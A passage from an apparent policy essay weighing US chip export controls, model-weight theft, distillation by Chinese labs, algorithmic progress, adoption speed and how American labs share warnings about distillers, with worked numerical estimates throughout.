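Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term and may speed up Chinese chip making in the long term. Graylin, an industry veteran who worked in China for 35 years, also thinks they accelerated China's search for alternatives. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls. Both views could be right, since China set its goal of leading the chip industry in 2014 but, by Chan's account, American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips, turned that goal into an urgent national effort.

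The net effect depends on timing. Suppose controls immediately halve China's compute but raise its yearly growth from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3. China then stays below the level it would have reached without controls for

*t* = ln 2 / ln(3/2.5) ≈ 3.8 years,

and is above it afterwards. If the controls raised growth only to 2.6, China would need almost 18 years to recover. Controls are therefore most attractive to someone who expects AI to transform military power within the next few years, and least attractive to someone who expects a contest lasting decades. Restrictions on chip-making machines help in both cases, since they also limit how fast China's own production can grow.

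### Stolen weights and secrets

In the clearest criminal case involving AI secrets, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos and that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these incidents involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Access to a model lets someone use it only until the developer notices, and Claude Code's source code is useless for building Claude itself.

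The American government's public accusations in 2026 likewise concerned distillation rather than stolen weights. That is mildly reassuring, but a skilled theft may go undetected, and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep quiet. Mahmood, another witness before the House committee, warned that China's state security services could eventually give much more support to attacks on American AI. RAND's assessment that no AI company could withstand a determined state dates from 2024, and little public evidence has emerged since then about how much the labs have improved their security.

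Larger models take longer to steal, which helps defenders. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about six hours. If the lab limited outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the theft would take 26 days, giving the security team far more time to notice. The limit is less useful against an employee who can walk out with a disk, so labs also have to restrict who can reach the machines.

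### Papers, open weights and people

American companies also gave away some of their most valuable methods. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM increases with model size, according to the online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Any country with enough chips could use the published design, so Google's invention did little to give the United States a lasting lead. American labs have since become much more secretive, which protects their newer methods but also slows the exchange of ideas among American researchers.

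Chinese labs now publish more than their American rivals, and Americans benefit from it. The American company Cursor built one of its programming models by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin argues that such openness makes Chinese labs "subsidiary development arms" for American ones. The same openness helps China win users abroad, so Washington faces a trade-off. Blocking Chinese models would deprive American start-ups of cheap tools, but if Washington allowed them, those start-ups would come to depend on a rival's technology.

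Researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs, and there is no log of what they take. Graylin estimates that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. Many work in American labs, so excluding them would reduce one espionage risk but send a great deal of expertise to Chinese competitors. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials suspected him of communist sympathies, kept him under partial house arrest for five years and deported him in 1955. He later led China's missile programme.

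### Independent invention

Some Chinese advances can't have come from distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer built it. DeepSeek designed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones, that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another version that handles up to a million tokens with much less memory. Chan presents such work as a response to scarcity, since a lab with few chips has to get more out of each one. The leader can't stop a rival from developing its own ideas, so it can only try to work faster or deny the rival the computing power it needs for experiments.

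In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave algorithmic progress more weight than his company's policy papers usually do. He wrote that it has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms. Anthropic's *2028* paper, by contrast, had said in May that most gains historically came from using more compute. Kaplan's claim and the *2028* paper's cover different periods, but they suggest different policies.

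China could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 32,000 of them could finish the run in 90 days. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. So a shortage of chips probably doesn't prevent a large Chinese company from training a model on the scale of most recent Claude models, if it knows the methods.

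The speed of algorithmic progress also determines how much time a lead in compute buys. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with one-seventh of the compute reaches the leader's present level after ln 7 / ln *g* years. Estimates of *g* vary enormously:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The first stage of training, 2012–2023 | 21 months |
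| 6 times | Scores combined from many benchmarks | 13 months |
| 16 times | Models from 2023–2025, low estimate | 8 months |
| 60 times | Models from 2023–2025, high estimate | 6 months |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the others appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The highest estimates include the later stages of training, where distillation is most useful, so some of that progress may come from copying. China's actual lag is shorter than any of the times in the table. Chinese labs must therefore be getting good methods quickly, or the compute gap between the leading labs' training runs must be much smaller than the gap between the two countries' total compute.

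If efficient methods spread quickly, a lead built on compute is worth only a few months. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Anthropic's argument that a lab with more chips can find better methods. On this view, the American advantage is finding the next method first, and it lasts as long as the method stays secret. Kaplan's statement therefore supports protecting research secrets more than it supports restricting chips.

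### Faster adoption

A follower can also gain more from slightly worse models by using them more. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that China is already doing this. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. DeepSeek's models are in use at 260 hospitals. China has 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, and 72 percent of Chinese people say they trust AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

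These figures are better evidence of industrial strength than of a lead in using frontier AI. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and don't need a language model, and a hospital that has installed DeepSeek may use it mostly for paperwork. Still, a country with many robots, sensors and engineers can probably start using a new model in its factories sooner than a country that has to build the factories first.

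China also has plenty of electricity. Its consumption grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 130 in the United States. If an H100 and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, 600 terawatt-hours could run almost 50 million of them for a year, more than twice the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. China therefore has the power for far more chips than it can get. Because electricity is cheap, Huawei can also make up for weaker, less efficient chips by linking hundreds of them into one system.

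The American armed forces may have lost much more than a few months by adopting AI slowly. Graylin cites reports that planners of the operations in Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then about 20 months old, because newer models were still waiting for security approval. By then, anyone could download better Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. If the reports are right, quicker approval would have improved the planners' tools more than any plausible increase in the American lead. Klaassen and McDonald recommend independent safety testing and protection for workers, because people who distrust AI will resist using it. Those measures make sense for hospitals and offices but would do little to speed up security approval at the Pentagon.

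### The leader's own restrictions

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut off access for everyone, including customers in allied countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported two weeks later that China's GLM-5.2 ranked second only to Fable for building websites, which made it the best model available for that work. The restriction was brief, but a foreign company choosing a supplier would remember that the US government could impose another.

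Sakana AI in Japan was already selling an alternative called Fugu Ultra. It is an orchestrator, a program that divides a job among several publicly available models and switches between them. Sakana advertised it as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and claimed it could match Mythos. An orchestrator can outperform each of its models if they fail on different tasks. With three models that each solve half of all tasks, it would solve 87.5 percent if their failures were independent and it always recognised the right answer. In practice, models often fail on the same tasks, so the gain is smaller.

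Fugu Ultra protects its users against the loss of any one supplier, but it still relies on American models. If Washington restricted all of them, Sakana would have to fall back on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. An American restriction could thus lead an ally's company to use Chinese technology. Graylin adds that chip controls have alienated allied countries' semiconductor companies, because these companies lose sales in China. The United States needs their governments to enforce the controls, above all the Dutch government, because ASML's machines are so hard to replace.

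Clearer rules would reduce these harms. If Washington published its criteria for restricting a model and promised allied customers continued access to older versions, those customers would have less reason to look for other suppliers. But Washington would have to accept that a few dangerous abilities might reach more people.

### Copying or talent?

American officials and Anthropic attribute much of China's progress to distillation and evasion of the chip controls, while Chan and Graylin give more credit to Chinese research. The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese labs have world-class talent, and Chan lists smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation among the reasons they have kept up. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of Beijing, calling theft "part of the reason".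 Graylin's main counterargument is that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. This shows that China has many capable researchers, but it does not rule out that they also copy.

The methods also depend on each other. A lab needs both skilled engineers and chips to turn millions of stolen answers into a better model. Efficient Chinese model designs make each smuggled chip more useful. It may therefore be impossible to say what percentage of the progress came from copying.

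It would be more useful to know what happens when copying stops. A lab that distils can't overtake the lab it copies by copying alone, because it has to wait for each new model, collect its answers and train on them. If American labs blocked distillation completely, the officials would be largely right if the Chinese lag grew from four months to a year, and Chan would be largely right if it grew only to five months. Kratsios suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up once American labs got better at detection. Chinese models have so far kept pace despite Anthropic's bans, but the bans have let too much copying through for this to be a fair test.

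### Sharing warnings without sharing secrets

Distillers move between American companies, so the companies have begun to warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic's cases suggest that a useful warning contains internet addresses, payment details and typical wording. A lab can share these when it notices hundreds of accounts sending similar requests at the same times and paying with the same cards, and the other labs can then search their own records for them. In February Anthropic confirmed some of its suspicions this way, because partners had seen the same people on their own platforms.

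Suppose a proxy network uses three labs' models, and each lab has a 40 percent chance of spotting it in a given month. If the labs detect independently and warn each other, the chance that all three learn of the network rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Sharing also makes it harder for a distiller to move to the least protected model, as Zhipu did. Anthropic wants Congress to make such exchanges easier, between labs and with the government. Competing labs have to be careful about what they discuss, since competition law forbids them to coordinate on matters such as prices.

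A lab can send these warnings without revealing how it trains its models. A consortium that pooled research would have to share those methods, and every additional person who knows a secret can leak it. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent among 500 people and 86 percent among 2,000. To bring the larger group's risk back down to 39 percent, the consortium would have to make each member about a quarter as likely to leak, which government vetting might achieve.

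The Genesis agreements limit this problem, because a company can contribute a model without explaining how the model was made. Warnings about distillation carry a smaller risk. A distiller who obtained a warning would learn which accounts to abandon and which habits had led to its detection. The labs therefore have to decide how much detail to make public, since Moonshot and Alibaba would see it too.
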